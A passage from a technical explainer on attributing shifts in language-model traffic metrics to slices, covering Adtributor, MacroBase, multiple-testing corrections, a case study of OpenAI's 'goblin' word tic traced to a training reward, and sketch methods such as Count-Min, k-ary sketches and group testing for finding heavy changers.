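F_v and A_v are the forecast and actual figures for that value, and F and A are the totals. The second score, surprise, measures how much the value's share of the total has moved. With p = F_v/F as the forecast share and q = A_v/A as the actual share,

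surprise = ½ [p log₂(2p/(p + q)) + q log₂(2q/(p + q))].

This is zero when the share stays the same. Its sum over all the values of an attribute is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure, from 0 to 1, of how much two distributions differ.

Bhagwan and colleagues use the example of a system that expected $100 of revenue and received $50 to show why both scores are needed. The table shows the best candidates from three attributes, with surprise calculated using the paper's formula.

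| Candidate | Forecast | Actual | Share of the drop explained | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre X | $94 | $47 | 94% | 0 |
| Advertisers A1, A3 and A4 | $80 | $29 | 102% | 0.04 |
| Mobile phones and tablets | $50 | $1 | 98% | 0.21 |

Data centre X accounts for 94% of the drop, but it also handles 94% of the revenue, so it would account for 94% of any drop that affected everyone equally. Phones and tablets went from half of the revenue to 2%, which suggests a fault specific to those devices. The advertisers can account for more than 100% of the drop because another advertiser's revenue rose slightly, offsetting part of their losses.

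The tool takes one attribute at a time and sorts its values by surprise. It goes down the list and keeps each value that explains more than 10% of the change, until the kept values together explain more than 67%. For device type, it keeps tablets (50%), then phones (48%), and stops. It then ranks the attributes by the total surprise of the values it kept and shows the top three. The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a choice, so it avoids comparing every possible set of values but may miss the best one.

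A refusal rate is a ratio of two counts, so the shares can't be added directly. For ratios, the tool changes one value's counts to their actual level, leaves the rest at the forecast, and records how far the overall ratio moves. In the earlier example, the baseline was 100 requests with 3.8 refusals, including 10 security questions with 2 refusals. Changing only the security questions to their new level of 20 questions and 5 refusals gives 6.8 refusals in 110 requests, or 6.2%. Changing only the general questions gives 4.0%. The increases are 2.4 and 0.2 points, so after scaling them to sum to 100%, the tool would assign about 92% of the rise to security questions. That figure helps locate the rise, but it can't show whether the model changed because it combines the mix and rate effects.

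In the main test, Bhagwan and colleagues compared the tool's conclusions with those of Microsoft's troubleshooters on 128 anomalies from two weeks in September 2013. They matched exactly in 118 cases. In four others, the tool was right and the troubleshooters were wrong, bringing its reported accuracy to 95.3%. A version without the surprise measure scored 20%. The tool took three to five minutes per anomaly, compared with an average of 73 minutes for people.

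The 95.3% figure includes any match in the tool's top three suggestions. Its first suggestion was right in 85 cases, or 66%. The correct answers came mostly from the judgement of the troubleshooters, who had already removed false alarms from the set. Even so, surprise made such a large difference that any search for a responsible slice should consider how much each slice's share has changed, as well as how much of the total it explains.

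### Searching combinations

Adtributor does not search combinations of attributes. Bhagwan and colleagues say that in about a year of monitoring they very rarely saw an advertising problem that took two attributes to explain. Operators of language models can't count on one attribute being enough. The sampling fault at Anthropic, for example, appeared only with particular batch sizes and model configurations.

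Checking every combination is slow, so MacroBase, the system that Bailis and colleagues built, prunes the search. It first separates abnormal records from normal ones, which for refusals would mean separating refused requests from answered ones. The search then has three steps:

1. Count each single value, such as one client version, among the refusals. Discard values below the minimum support, then discard those whose rate ratio is too low.
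2. Combine the surviving values, and keep the combinations that still have enough support among the refusals.
3. Count those combinations among the answered requests, calculate their rate ratios, and discard the low ones.

Starting with the refusals saves time because there are far fewer of them. Bailis and colleagues found that searching the two groups separately took 3.2 times as long on average.

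Pruning by support is safe because a combination can't contain more refusals than any of its parts. If a client version has too few refusals, so does that version combined with any topic. Pruning by rate ratio, however, can discard the parts of a combination that has a high ratio. Suppose a fault occurs only when a particular client is served by a particular model version, and each handles an independent, random 10% of the traffic. The model refuses 30% of requests that have both and 2% of all others, a ratio of 15. But only a tenth of the client's requests reach the faulty version, so the client's overall refusal rate is 4.8% and its ratio is 2.4. The model version has the same ratio. MacroBase's tests used a minimum ratio of 3, which would make the search discard both values at the first step and never examine the pair.

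*DIFF*, by Abuzaid, Kraft and colleagues, turns this search into an operator for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An analyst gives the operator two tables of records, a list of attributes, minimum values for support and ratio, and a limit on how many attributes to combine. According to the paper, the operator covers uses at Microsoft and Facebook and can run up to ten times as fast as earlier tools. *Multi-Relational Algebra for Multi-Granular Data Analytics* (2023) includes a shift in the mean among its measures, which would suit a numerical behaviour such as the length of answers.

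The choice of tables determines what the operator finds. If the analyst compares this week's refusals with this week's answered requests, the operator finds slices with a high refusal rate, including those where the rate has always been high. If she compares this week's refusals with last week's, it finds slices that make up a larger share of refusals than before, though some may do so only because they contain more requests.

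Bailis and colleagues tested MacroBase on a million simulated readings from thousands of devices, some of them faulty. It identified every faulty device and no others. When they swapped readings between faulty and healthy devices, the results stayed accurate until about a quarter of the readings were wrong. This tolerance for errors matters for language models because an operator usually relies on an automatic classifier to recognise refusals, and it will make mistakes.

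MacroBase was also tested on clusters of eleven database servers, one of them faulty. It ranked the faulty server first 86.1% of the time across nine kinds of fault, and 93.8% of the time without the kind it handled worst, a badly written query, which showed up in different measurements from the ones the researchers had selected. In production at a company that monitors driving, MacroBase found a previously unknown battery problem specific to one device. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many problems it missed there.

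### False alarms among thousands of slices

A search over many slices will find some that look unusual by chance. Suppose a log has 20 attributes with 10 possible values each. There are 190 ways to choose two attributes and 100 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 19,000 slices. If nothing has changed and the analyst tests each slice at the usual 5% level, about 950 will appear to have changed. Using three attributes would give 1.14 million slices and about 57,000 false alarms.

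The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 19,000 tests, a slice has to differ by about 4.7 standard errors instead of 1.96. A slice that just passes a single test at 5% would need nearly six times as much data to pass the corrected test. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's less strict method, from 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of reporting any false alarm.

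Bailis and colleagues argue that multiple testing is a smaller problem for a system like theirs than for a medical study. They give three reasons: pruning removes many tests, real faults often have rate ratios in the tens or hundreds, and a busy service has millions of records. The last two are persuasive for large faults. The pruning argument is weaker because the search uses the same refusals to drop some slices and then to test the rest, so an analyst who counted only the surviving slices would correct too little for multiple testing.

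Held-out confirmation avoids this difficulty. The analyst randomly divides the accounts into two halves, searches one half as freely as she likes, and picks the most suspicious slices. She then tests only those slices on the other half. If she tests 20, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.25% per slice, or about 3 standard errors. The drawback is that each half has less data, and the standard errors still need the adjustment for clustering.

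She should divide the traffic by account, not by request. Otherwise one person's unusual afternoon could put refusals in both halves and make a pattern from a single account look confirmed. She should also report the estimate from the second half, because a slice that tops a list of thousands probably scored that high partly by luck. Traffic from the following day can replace the second half if the fault is still present.

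### Merging overlapping slices

Slices that pass these tests often describe the same requests. In one of Bailis and colleagues' tests, a query on spending by candidates for the United States Congress returned 1,710 explanations. MacroBase's documentation gives a smaller example, a search for unusually high usage:

| Location | Version | Rate ratio | Support | Abnormal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
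| Canada | 2 | 1.5 | 21% | 8 |
| Any | 1 | 10.5 | 79% | 30 |
| Canada | 1 | 46.4 | 79% | 30 |
| Canada | Any | infinite | 100% | 38 |

The four supports add up to 279%, so they can't be separate contributions. All 38 abnormal records came from Canada, so Canada's rate ratio is infinite. Version 1 accounts for 30 of them, with or without the restriction to Canada, and version 2 accounts for the other 8. The four rows therefore describe a single problem, which occurs in Canada and is worse there on version 1.

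An analyst can apply the same reasoning to a longer list of slices. She picks the strongest slice, removes its requests from both tables and recalculates the scores of the others. Any slice whose ratio falls to about 1 was unusual only because it overlapped with the one she picked. She repeats this until no slice passes the thresholds, then checks whether the rate varies inside each slice she picked, as it does between versions in Canada. This procedure can't separate two attributes that always occur together, for example when one company's employees are the only users of a client version, because their slices contain the same requests. She would have to vary one attribute while keeping the other fixed.

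### The goblin investigation

OpenAI found the first clue in its goblin investigation in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

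A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysts found that the mentions came disproportionately from people who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which gives a lift of about 27 (the maximum for a slice of that size is 40) and a rate ratio of about 78. Searching a single attribute would have been enough to find this slice once someone had decided to count the word.

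OpenAI found that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. We can roughly estimate how much of the rise came from Nerdy if we assume that its 66.7% share of mentions also applies to GPT-5.4 and that each personality kept its share of the traffic. For every 100 mentions under GPT-5.4, Nerdy's count would then have risen from about 2 to 67. If mentions in all other traffic grew at the default personality's rate, they rose from about 20 to 33, and Nerdy accounts for 83% of the total rise. If they grew at Quirky's rate, Nerdy still accounts for 69%.

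OpenAI reasoned that if the models were merely reflecting a fashion on the internet, the mentions would be spread more evenly. It thought that the Nerdy system prompt, which told the model to be playful with language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, explained part of the quirkiness. But the mentions had also increased from one model release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

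The relevant stage was reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from this stage that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. It identified the Nerdy reward this way, which gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

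Comparing answers to the same task ruled out the explanation that some tasks led to both goblins and high scores. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured the words. The reward may also have favoured playful answers in general, which happened to contain more creatures. Either way, training would have made the creatures more common.

The audit didn't explain why the habit also grew, by nearly the same proportion, in training samples without the Nerdy prompt. When two rates grow by the same proportion, their ratio stays the same, so a search based on rate ratios would keep flagging the Nerdy prompt just as strongly while the habit spread to users without that prompt.

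Mentions grew much less evenly in ChatGPT itself, about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality and only 1.6-fold under the default. The two results may be compatible, because the first tracks samples during training and the second compares two released models that differed in many ways. But the growth in training doesn't show how much ordinary users saw.

OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate chosen answers. Those examples contained the habit without the Nerdy prompt that had originally produced it. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and on further investigation it also found raccoons, trolls,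 ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a simple count of animal names would have exaggerated the problem.

The fall in mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality is weak evidence about what caused them. If every Nerdy user had switched to a setting where mentions occurred at the average rate for other traffic, mentions would have dropped by about 66% whether the system prompt or the training was responsible.

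The renewed rise in GPT-5.5 better distinguishes the two explanations because that model never had a Nerdy setting. The Nerdy system prompt can't explain the rise, but habits carried over in training data can. A stricter test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Still, the audit, the parallel rise in training and the contaminated fine-tuning data together are strong evidence that the cause was in training.

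The fix therefore had to go beyond the slice. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

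## Compact summaries that register change across millions of keys

To see how much a key's count has changed, an analyst needs the count in both windows. A small table is enough for client versions or personality settings, but prompt fragments or sequences of tool calls can number in the tens of millions. For these, the analyst can use a **sketch**, a small table of counters that approximates the counts without listing the keys. Hash functions assign each key to its counters. Each function turns a key, such as an account name, into a number that looks random but is always the same for that key.

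### When exact counts become impractical

Liu, Yu and Yang (2026), in *When Fancy Eviction Fails*, studied a week of traffic at a public language-model service to learn which parts of prompts a server should keep in memory. The week's 327,500 requests contained 39.6 million distinct blocks of 16 tokens. More than half of the blocks came from requests that were not part of a longer conversation, and 85% of those blocks appeared exactly once. Tool calls can also produce many distinct keys: an agent with 30 tools can make 24.3 million different sequences of five calls.

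Even so, an exact table of 39.6 million keys would fit on one ordinary server, taking about 630 megabytes at 16 bytes per key. A service with a thousand times the traffic might need hundreds of gigabytes for every window, and a good baseline may require many windows. *Distributed Recoverable Sketches (Extended Version)* (2025) attributes the use of sketches in network monitoring to different limits. Packets arrive too fast, and routers have too little fast memory, to keep a counter for every connection. Those limits matter much less for language models, which do far more work on each request. An operator who only wants to count accounts probably doesn't need a sketch.

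Limited retention is another reason to use a sketch. An operator that deletes prompts after 30 days can't go back and count a phrase that nobody thought to count at the time. A sketch contains no text, so the operator may be able to keep it longer. It isn't fully anonymous, however, because anyone who has the hash functions and guesses a prompt can look up roughly how often people sent it.

Sketches also suit a service that runs on many servers. Each server fills its own table using the same hash functions, and a central machine adds the tables together, counter by counter. The result is the same as if one machine had processed all the traffic.

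### Heavy hitters and heavy changers

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day from 5 million accounts. One large customer sends 400,000 requests on Monday and 404,000 on Tuesday. A small customer sends 200 on Monday and 10,000 on Tuesday, a fiftyfold rise.

A **heavy hitter** is a key whose count in one period exceeds a threshold, usually a fixed share of the total. If the threshold is 1%, or 100,000 requests, the large customer is a heavy hitter on both days and the small one on neither. A **heavy changer** is a key whose count differs greatly between two periods. The small customer's count rose by 9,800 requests and the large customer's by 4,000, so the small customer is the heavier changer.

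In *What's new*, Cormode and Muthukrishnan (2005) use the term "deltoids" for keys whose counts change greatly, and distinguish absolute, relative and variational differences (the last concerns how much a count varies over several periods). Ranking by relative change can fill the list with small accounts, because an account that goes from 1 request to 50 has grown fiftyfold, and among 5 million accounts there may be thousands like it. Ranking by absolute change avoids this problem but can miss a small account whose behaviour has changed completely.

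Good methods for finding heavy hitters don't necessarily find heavy changers. Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou (2009), in *Finding the Frequent Items in Streams of Data*, compared several heavy-hitter methods on 10 million packets of web traffic, and SpaceSaving did best among those that store a list of keys. It keeps a fixed number of keys with their counts. When the list is full, a new key replaces the one with the smallest count and starts with that count plus one. SpaceSaving found every heavy hitter with no false positives, using less than a megabyte. The fastest sketch was five to ten times slower than the fastest list method.

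But SpaceSaving can overcount a key by as much as the total traffic divided by the length of the list. With 10 million requests and a list of 1,000 keys, the error can reach 10,000 requests, as many as the small customer sent on Tuesday. On Monday, the customer would probably not have been on the list.

### Count-Min and Count-Sketch

*A survey of sketches in traffic measurement* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 90 designs and describes Count-Min as the most widely applied. A Count-Min sketch has d rows of w counters, each row with its own hash function. When a request arrives, the sketch adds 1 to one counter in every row. To estimate a key's count, the analyst looks up its counter in each row and takes the smallest value. Other keys share those counters and can only make them larger, so the smallest value is closest to the true count.

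Count-Min's guarantee has two parameters, ε for the size of the error and δ for the chance of exceeding it. If w is at least e/ε (e ≈ 2.718) and d is at least ln(1/δ), the estimate is too high by at most ε times the total traffic, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the sketch needs 5 rows of 27,183 counters, which take up about half a megabyte. With 10 million requests, the error is at most 1,000 in at least 99% of cases. That is accurate enough to notice the small customer's 10,000 requests, but an account that appears to have sent 800 might have sent none.

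Count-Sketch reduces this bias by using a second hash function in each row to assign every key a plus or minus sign. A request adds 1 to its key's counter in that row if the sign is plus and subtracts 1 if it is minus. To estimate a key's count, the analyst multiplies the key's counter in each row by its sign in that row, then takes the median over the rows. The counts of other keys that share a counter tend to cancel out instead of inflating the estimate.

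In *Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams* (2002), Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton introduced Count-Sketch and used it to find the largest changes in frequency between two periods. They were interested in search engines, where the queries that change most show what people have just become curious about. Their method subtracts the first period's queries from the counters, adds the second period's, and goes through both sets again to estimate each query's change. They believed nobody had studied this problem before. They left open how to find the largest percentage changes, or how to balance percentage against absolute change.

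Count-Min's rule of taking the smallest counter doesn't work on a table of differences, because keys whose counts have fallen can pull a shared counter below the true change just as easily as keys whose counts have risen can push it above.

### The k-ary sketch

Krishnamurthy, Sen and colleagues (*Sketch-based Change Detection*, 2003) designed the k-ary sketch to find changes in internet traffic. It has H rows of K counters. It is faster than Count-Sketch because it doesn't use random signs, and it corrects afterwards for keys that share a counter.

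Each request has a key a and a weight u. For every row i, the sketch uses that row's hash function h_i to choose a counter and adds the weight:

T[i][h_i(a)] = T[i][h_i(a)] + u

The sketch tracks traffic if every request has a weight of 1, output if the weight is the number of tokens in the answer, and refusals if the weight is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

Each counter is a sum over the keys that use it. This property, called **linearity**, lets an analyst compare two periods without a list of keys. If Monday's and Tuesday's sketches use the same hash functions, the same keys share the same counter on both days. Suppose the two customers in the example share a counter that nobody else uses, and it reads 400,200 on Monday and 414,000 on Tuesday. The difference of 13,800 is the sum of the two customers' changes, 4,000 and 9,800.

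The same argument applies to any weighted sum of past sketches, so the analyst can replace Monday's counts with a forecast. One common forecast, the exponentially weighted moving average, gives a fraction α of the weight to the latest observation and the rest to the previous forecast:

forecast for today = α × (yesterday's count) + (1 − α) × (yesterday's forecast)

Applying this formula to each counter produces the same table as forecasting every key separately and adding up the forecasts. Subtracting this forecast table from today's sketch leaves a sketch of the forecast errors. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used six forecasting methods, none of which allowed for daily or weekly cycles. If a chatbot gets less traffic at weekends, its operator could use the sketch from the same hour a week earlier as the forecast.

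Linearity doesn't extend to ratios, because a counter's percentage change isn't the sum of its keys' percentage changes. Subtracting sketches therefore can't show which account grew fiftyfold, and a sketch can't directly track an account's refusal rate. It can, however, track excess refusals, meaning those above the usual rate. If the usual rate is 2%, the operator can add 0.98 for each refusal and subtract 0.02 for each answered request. An account that the model refuses 2% of the time then totals zero however many requests it sends, so growth alone won't make it look suspicious. If an account with a persistently high refusal rate grows, its excess refusals will still rise, which is a mix effect.

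### Estimating one key's change

A counter holds the key's own change v plus, on average, a share 1/K of all other keys' changes. If sum is the total of all the counters in the row, the expected value of the counter is

v + (sum − v)/K.

Setting this equal to the observed value T and solving for v gives the estimate for one row:

v = (T − sum/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The final estimate is the median over the H rows.

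Suppose six keys changed by +30, +12, −10, +4, +3 and +1, and the sketch has three rows of four counters. In the first row, the key that rose by 30 shares the first counter with the key that rose by 4, and the row is [34, 2, 3, 1]. The row sums to 40, an average of 10 per counter, so the estimate for the key that rose by 30 is (34 − 10)/0.75 = 32. This is 2 too high because the key that shares its counter added 4, while the five other keys added an average of only 2.5 per counter.

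| Row | Counters | The key's counter | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34, 2, 3, 1 | 34 | 32 |
| 2 | 3, 42, −6, 1 | 42 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 15, −10, 31, 4 | 31 | 28 |

In the second row, the key shares a counter with another key that rose by 12, which distorts that row's estimate. The median is unaffected at 32, whereas the mean would be 34.2.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The analyst also has to decide how large a change deserves an alarm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compare each change with the second moment F₂, the sum of the squares of all the changes. They estimate it from each row with

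F₂ = K/(K − 1) × (sum of the squared counters) − sum²/(K − 1)

and again take the median. The second term corrects for keys that share a counter. A key sets off the alarm if its estimated change is larger than θ√F₂, where θ is a multiplier that the operator chooses.

In the example, the true F₂ is 1,170 and the median estimate is 1,203, whose square root is 34.7. With θ at 0.5, the threshold is about 17, so the key estimated at 32 sets off an alarm. The key that fell by 10 also does, because the sketch estimates its fall at 21. Four counters per row are far too few for real use.

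The variance of a single row's estimate is at most F₂/(K − 1). Suppose every account in the service with 5 million accounts, except the two customers, changed by 2 requests. Then √F₂ is about 11,500, and with 32,768 counters in a row, the standard error is at most 63 requests. At a θ of 0.05, the threshold is about 575, and both customers' changes easily exceed it. If the analyst had sketched Tuesday's traffic without subtracting Monday's, the bound on the standard error would be about 2,230 requests. Nearly all of that comes from the small chance of sharing a counter with the large customer, whose steady 400,000 requests cancel out in the subtraction.

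The threshold is relative to the other changes in the same period, so at most 1/θ² keys can truly exceed it (400 at a θ of 0.05), which keeps the list of alarms manageable. But one very large change can hide the rest. If a runaway script added a million requests on Tuesday, the threshold would rise to about 50,000 and neither customer would exceed it. Once the analyst knows which account ran the script, she can subtract that account's change from its counters and recalculate the threshold.

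Krishnamurthy and colleagues also derive limits on the chance of a mistake. With 20 rows of 65,536 counters and θ at 1/32, the chance of a false alarm for a key at less than half the threshold is below 9.5 in ten million. Over 39.6 million keys, this still allows up to 38 false alarms. With 5 rows, the same formula gives a limit of about 3%, which is too high to be useful for so many keys. Actual errors may be much rarer than the formula allows, but using so few rows has to be justified by tests.

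### Tests on internet traffic

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested their method on four hours of records from ten routers in the backbone of a large internet provider, nearly 190 million records in all. They used the destination address as the key and the number of bytes as the weight. For all ten routers, they compared the total size of the forecast errors, as estimated from sketches, with the exact figure. The estimate was never more than 3.5% off, even with a single row of 1,024 counters.

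They checked the accuracy for individual addresses on three of the routers, with 5.3 million, 12.7 million and over 60 million records. For each interval of one or five minutes, they ranked the addresses by forecast error, first using exact values and then using estimates from the sketch. On the busiest router, with 5 rows of 32,768 counters, the two rankings shared about 95% of their top 1,000 addresses and almost all of their top 50 or 100. With only 8,192 counters per row, the sketch needed at least nine rows for high agreement.

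Some of the missing addresses were only lower in the sketch's ranking. When the researchers made the sketch's list up to one and a half times as long, it included more of the top changes found by the exact method. With 32,768 counters per row and an alarm threshold θ of 0.05, the sketch missed fewer than 1% of the alarms that the exact method raised on the busiest router.

Both methods used the same forecasts, so these figures measure how much accuracy the compression loses. They don't show whether the flagged changes were faults, attacks or ordinary surges, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues say they had not yet applied the method to detecting anomalies. The choice of forecast may matter more than the compression. In at least a fifth of cases, randomly chosen forecast settings produced errors at least twice as large as tuned settings did.

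The tests also required the original records. A sketch can estimate the change for any given key, but it doesn't store the keys themselves, so the researchers went through the records a second time to get them. An operator that had deleted its logs would need another way to recover the keys.

Sketching is unlikely to be too slow for language model traffic. A 400 MHz computer took just over a second to hash 10 million keys, a whole day's traffic for the service in the example, and update a sketch with 5 rows of 65,536 counters.

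### Sketches in the monitoring of AI models

Companies use sketches to monitor AI models, but the documented uses don't track changes in individual keys. Nigenda and colleagues describe Amazon's monitoring service, in which each machine keeps a running sum and count of a model's outputs. The service adds these together across machines and hours to find the overall mean, and uses more complex sketches for medians and histograms.

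WhyLabs offers a similar open-source tool, whylogs. According to BigDATAwire (2022), its users include Yahoo Japan and the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, and it builds on Apache DataSketches, a library that Yahoo designed for analysing web logs. The software calculates its statistics on the customer's own system, so the raw data never leave it, according to *How one cloud provider monitors AI performance remotely without risking exposure*, written by an investor in WhyLabs. A talk at PyData (2023), a conference for data scientists, presented whylogs as a way to monitor large language models.

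These tools summarise how a quantity is distributed over all requests. They can show that the median answer has become longer, but not which of a million accounts received the longer answers. No language model operator appears to have published an account of using a sketch to find heavy changers in its traffic. Some research does the reverse, such as *LLM-Sketch* (2025), which uses a language model to improve sketches of network traffic.

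The evidence that k-ary sketches work comes from internet addresses, and prompt fragments differ in ways that affect the results. The many fragments that appear only once add fairly little error. If each of the 39.6 million blocks that Liu and colleagues counted had changed by 1, the standard error in a row of 32,768 counters would be about 35, so a fragment that rose by 500 would still stand out.

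Long conversations are a bigger problem. A language model usually receives the whole conversation again at every turn, and Liu and colleagues found one session with 412 requests. The longest 1% of requests in their data had more than 219,000 tokens, or about 13,700 blocks. A single long session could therefore raise the counts of thousands of blocks by hundreds each and fill the list of the top 1,000 changes. To prevent this, the operator could update the sketch only when a session first sends a block, so that each count reflects the number of sessions containing that block.

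## Recovering the changed keys from a summary

A k-ary sketch can estimate the change in any key that an analyst specifies, but it can't list the keys that changed. Someone who has only the counters must try every possible key. A service with five million customers can check its whole list of accounts in seconds, but checking every possible piece of text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ different blocks of 16 tokens. Network researchers face a smaller version of the same problem. *A Fast and Compact Invertible Sketch for Network-Wide Heavy Flow Detection* (Tang, Huang and Lee, 2019) puts the number of possible connections at 2¹⁰⁴.

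### Early workarounds

The simplest way to recover the changed keys is to make a second pass through the logs, as in the tests of the k-ary sketch. This is also the most accurate way, since the analyst can count the suspicious keys exactly during that pass. But Cormode and Muthukrishnan point out that network operators don't normally keep full records of their traffic.

Another approach is to keep the sketch and test the keys that appear later. This will catch a runaway script that is still running, because its next request supplies a key to test. But customers who have left and phrases that people have stopped using won't appear again, so this approach misses the largest falls.

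The operator can also keep a short list of candidates alongside the sketch, adding a key whenever its estimated count passes a threshold. In Tang and colleagues' tests on internet traffic, a Count-Min sketch with such a list was the most accurate overall at finding heavy changers, but it missed some at almost every memory size. The alternative is to design the sketch so that the operator can recover the keys from the counters alone.

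### Group testing

The idea comes from medicine. In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed a way to screen army recruits for syphilis with fewer tests. Doctors would mix blood from five men and test the mixture (Gilbert and Strauss, 2006, *Group Testing in Statistical Signal Recovery*). A negative result would clear all five, and after a positive result the doctors would test each man separately. When 1% of recruits are infected, 4.9% of the mixtures test positive, so the method needs about a quarter as many tests as individual screening.

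The army never used it, because the test could miss an infected sample diluted with blood from more than eight or nine healthy men. Counters have a similar weakness, since small changes in many keys can hide a large change in one.

Dorfman's plan is adaptive, meaning that the second round of tests depends on the results of the first. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) concentrates on nonadaptive designs, which fix every group in advance. Traffic requires a nonadaptive design, because the requests are gone by the time anyone knows which groups look suspicious.

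### Reading an identity from bit counters

Suppose a service has 16 accounts, numbered 0 to 15, and writes each number in binary. Account 13 is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 0 + 1. For each group of accounts, the service keeps one counter for total requests and one for each of the four binary digits. When an account sends a request, the service adds 1 to its group's total and to the counter for every digit that is 1 in the account's number. At the end of the second window, the analyst subtracts the first window's counters from the second's.

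If account 13 has sent 50 more requests and nobody else in the group has changed, the four digit counters read 50, 50, 0, 50. The analyst replaces each large number with 1 and each small one with 0, and gets 1101, which is 13 in binary. Twenty digit counters per group are enough for a million accounts, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

The table shows what happens when account 6 (0110) is in the same group and has also changed. The analyst treats anything above 25 as large.

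| Change in 13 | Change in 6 | Total | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | Account 13 |
| +50 | +3 | 53 | 50 | 53 | 3 | 50 | Account 13 |
| +50 | +50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | Rejected |
| +50 | −50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | −50 | 50 | Missed |

In the third row, every digit counter is large, so an analyst who looked only at those counters would read 1111 and blame account 15, which did nothing. To prevent this, Cormode and Muthukrishnan also calculate the change for accounts whose digit is 0, which is the total minus the digit counter. For the 8s digit that is 100 − 50 = 50, so accounts with a 1 in that position and accounts with a 0 have both changed a lot. The group must therefore contain at least two large changes, and the method rejects it. A further check confirms that the recovered account belongs to the group.

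In the fourth row the changes cancel out to a total of zero, so the search never checks the digit counters. The 8s and 1s counters do show that one account rose by 50, and the 2s counter shows that another fell by 50. But the 4s counter would be the same whether those accounts were 13 and 6 or 9 and 2.

The usual remedy for both failures is to assign the accounts to groups several times, each time with a different hash function. With 2,000 groups and four assignments, accounts 13 and 6 have a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing a group in any one assignment, and are very unlikely to share one in all four.

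Cormode and Muthukrishnan use the same reasoning to decide how many groups are enough. With 2/ε groups, the other keys in a group contribute, on average, at most ε/2 of the total change. The chance that they contribute more than ε of it is at most a half, so the chance that this happens in all of t independent assignments is at most 1/2ᵗ. They say that three or four assignments can be enough in practice.

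For a million accounts, an ε of 0.001 and four assignments, the method needs 2,000 × 4 × 21 = 168,000 counters, about a sixth of the million that an exact table would need. The reduction is much larger for fragments of prompts. An operator can hash each fragment to a 64-bit number, its fingerprint, and use that as the key. The sketch then needs 520,000 counters, however many millions of fragments there are. But the analyst recovers a fingerprint instead of the words. To read the text, she has to find a matching fragment in stored or later traffic, as in the early workarounds, though she now has only a few fragments to look for.

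Repetition stops helping when too many keys change by similar amounts. Suppose usage changes for 2,000 large accounts at the weekend, falling for office customers and rising for hobbyists. With 2,000 groups, each account has a 63% chance of sharing a group with at least one of the others in a single assignment, and a 16% chance of sharing one in all four. Using the previous weekend as the baseline should avoid most of these changes.

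### Absolute, relative and variational change

The bit-counter method separates the way it forms groups from the test it applies to each one, so it can look for other kinds of change if a suitable test exists. Cormode and Muthukrishnan define three:

- **Absolute change** is the difference between a key's two counts. A key qualifies if its difference exceeds a chosen fraction φ of the sum of all keys' differences, ignoring signs.
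- **Relative change** is the ratio of the two counts.
- **Variational change** is the variance of a key's counts over several periods.

Absolute change is the easiest kind to detect because the change in a group's total is the sum of the changes in its keys. Cormode and Muthukrishnan's *What's hot and what's not* also used group testing, to track the most frequent items in a database from which users can delete records. Subtracting a baseline is like deleting the requests counted in it.

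Ratios aren't additive, so the test for relative change needs two different tables. One holds the sum of the current window's counts in each group, and the other holds the sum of the reciprocals of the baseline counts. The test then multiplies the two sums for each group. In the earlier example, a small customer went from 200 requests on Monday to 10,000 on Tuesday. If that customer is alone in a group, the product is 10,000 × 1/200 = 50, which is the correct ratio.

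This test never underestimates a ratio, but it can greatly overestimate one. If the small customer shares its group with an account that sent two requests each day, the product is 10,002 × (1/200 + 1/2), or about 5,051. A service with millions of nearly inactive accounts would routinely get results like this.

Using reciprocals also means that the service has to know each account's final count for Monday before it can build the table. An account's reciprocal falls from 1 after its first request to ½ after its second, so the service can't add a fixed amount for each request. Cormode and Muthukrishnan left open the problem of how to avoid needing the final counts in advance. A more practical method is to recover the keys with large absolute changes and then estimate each one's baseline count to get its ratio, though this misses small accounts.

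Variational change helps detect behaviour that comes and goes, such as a script that runs every third day. The operator has to keep a table for each period, so storage grows with the number of periods. A group's variance also isn't generally the sum of its keys' variances. For example, two accounts that are busy on alternate days can have a steady combined total. One solution is to give each key a random plus or minus sign, as Count-Sketch does, so that the interactions between different keys cancel out on average.

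In Cormode and Muthukrishnan's tests on real network traffic, their methods recovered almost all of the keys with significant changes. They used telephone data to test the version that finds relative changes.

### Majority voting in MV-Sketch

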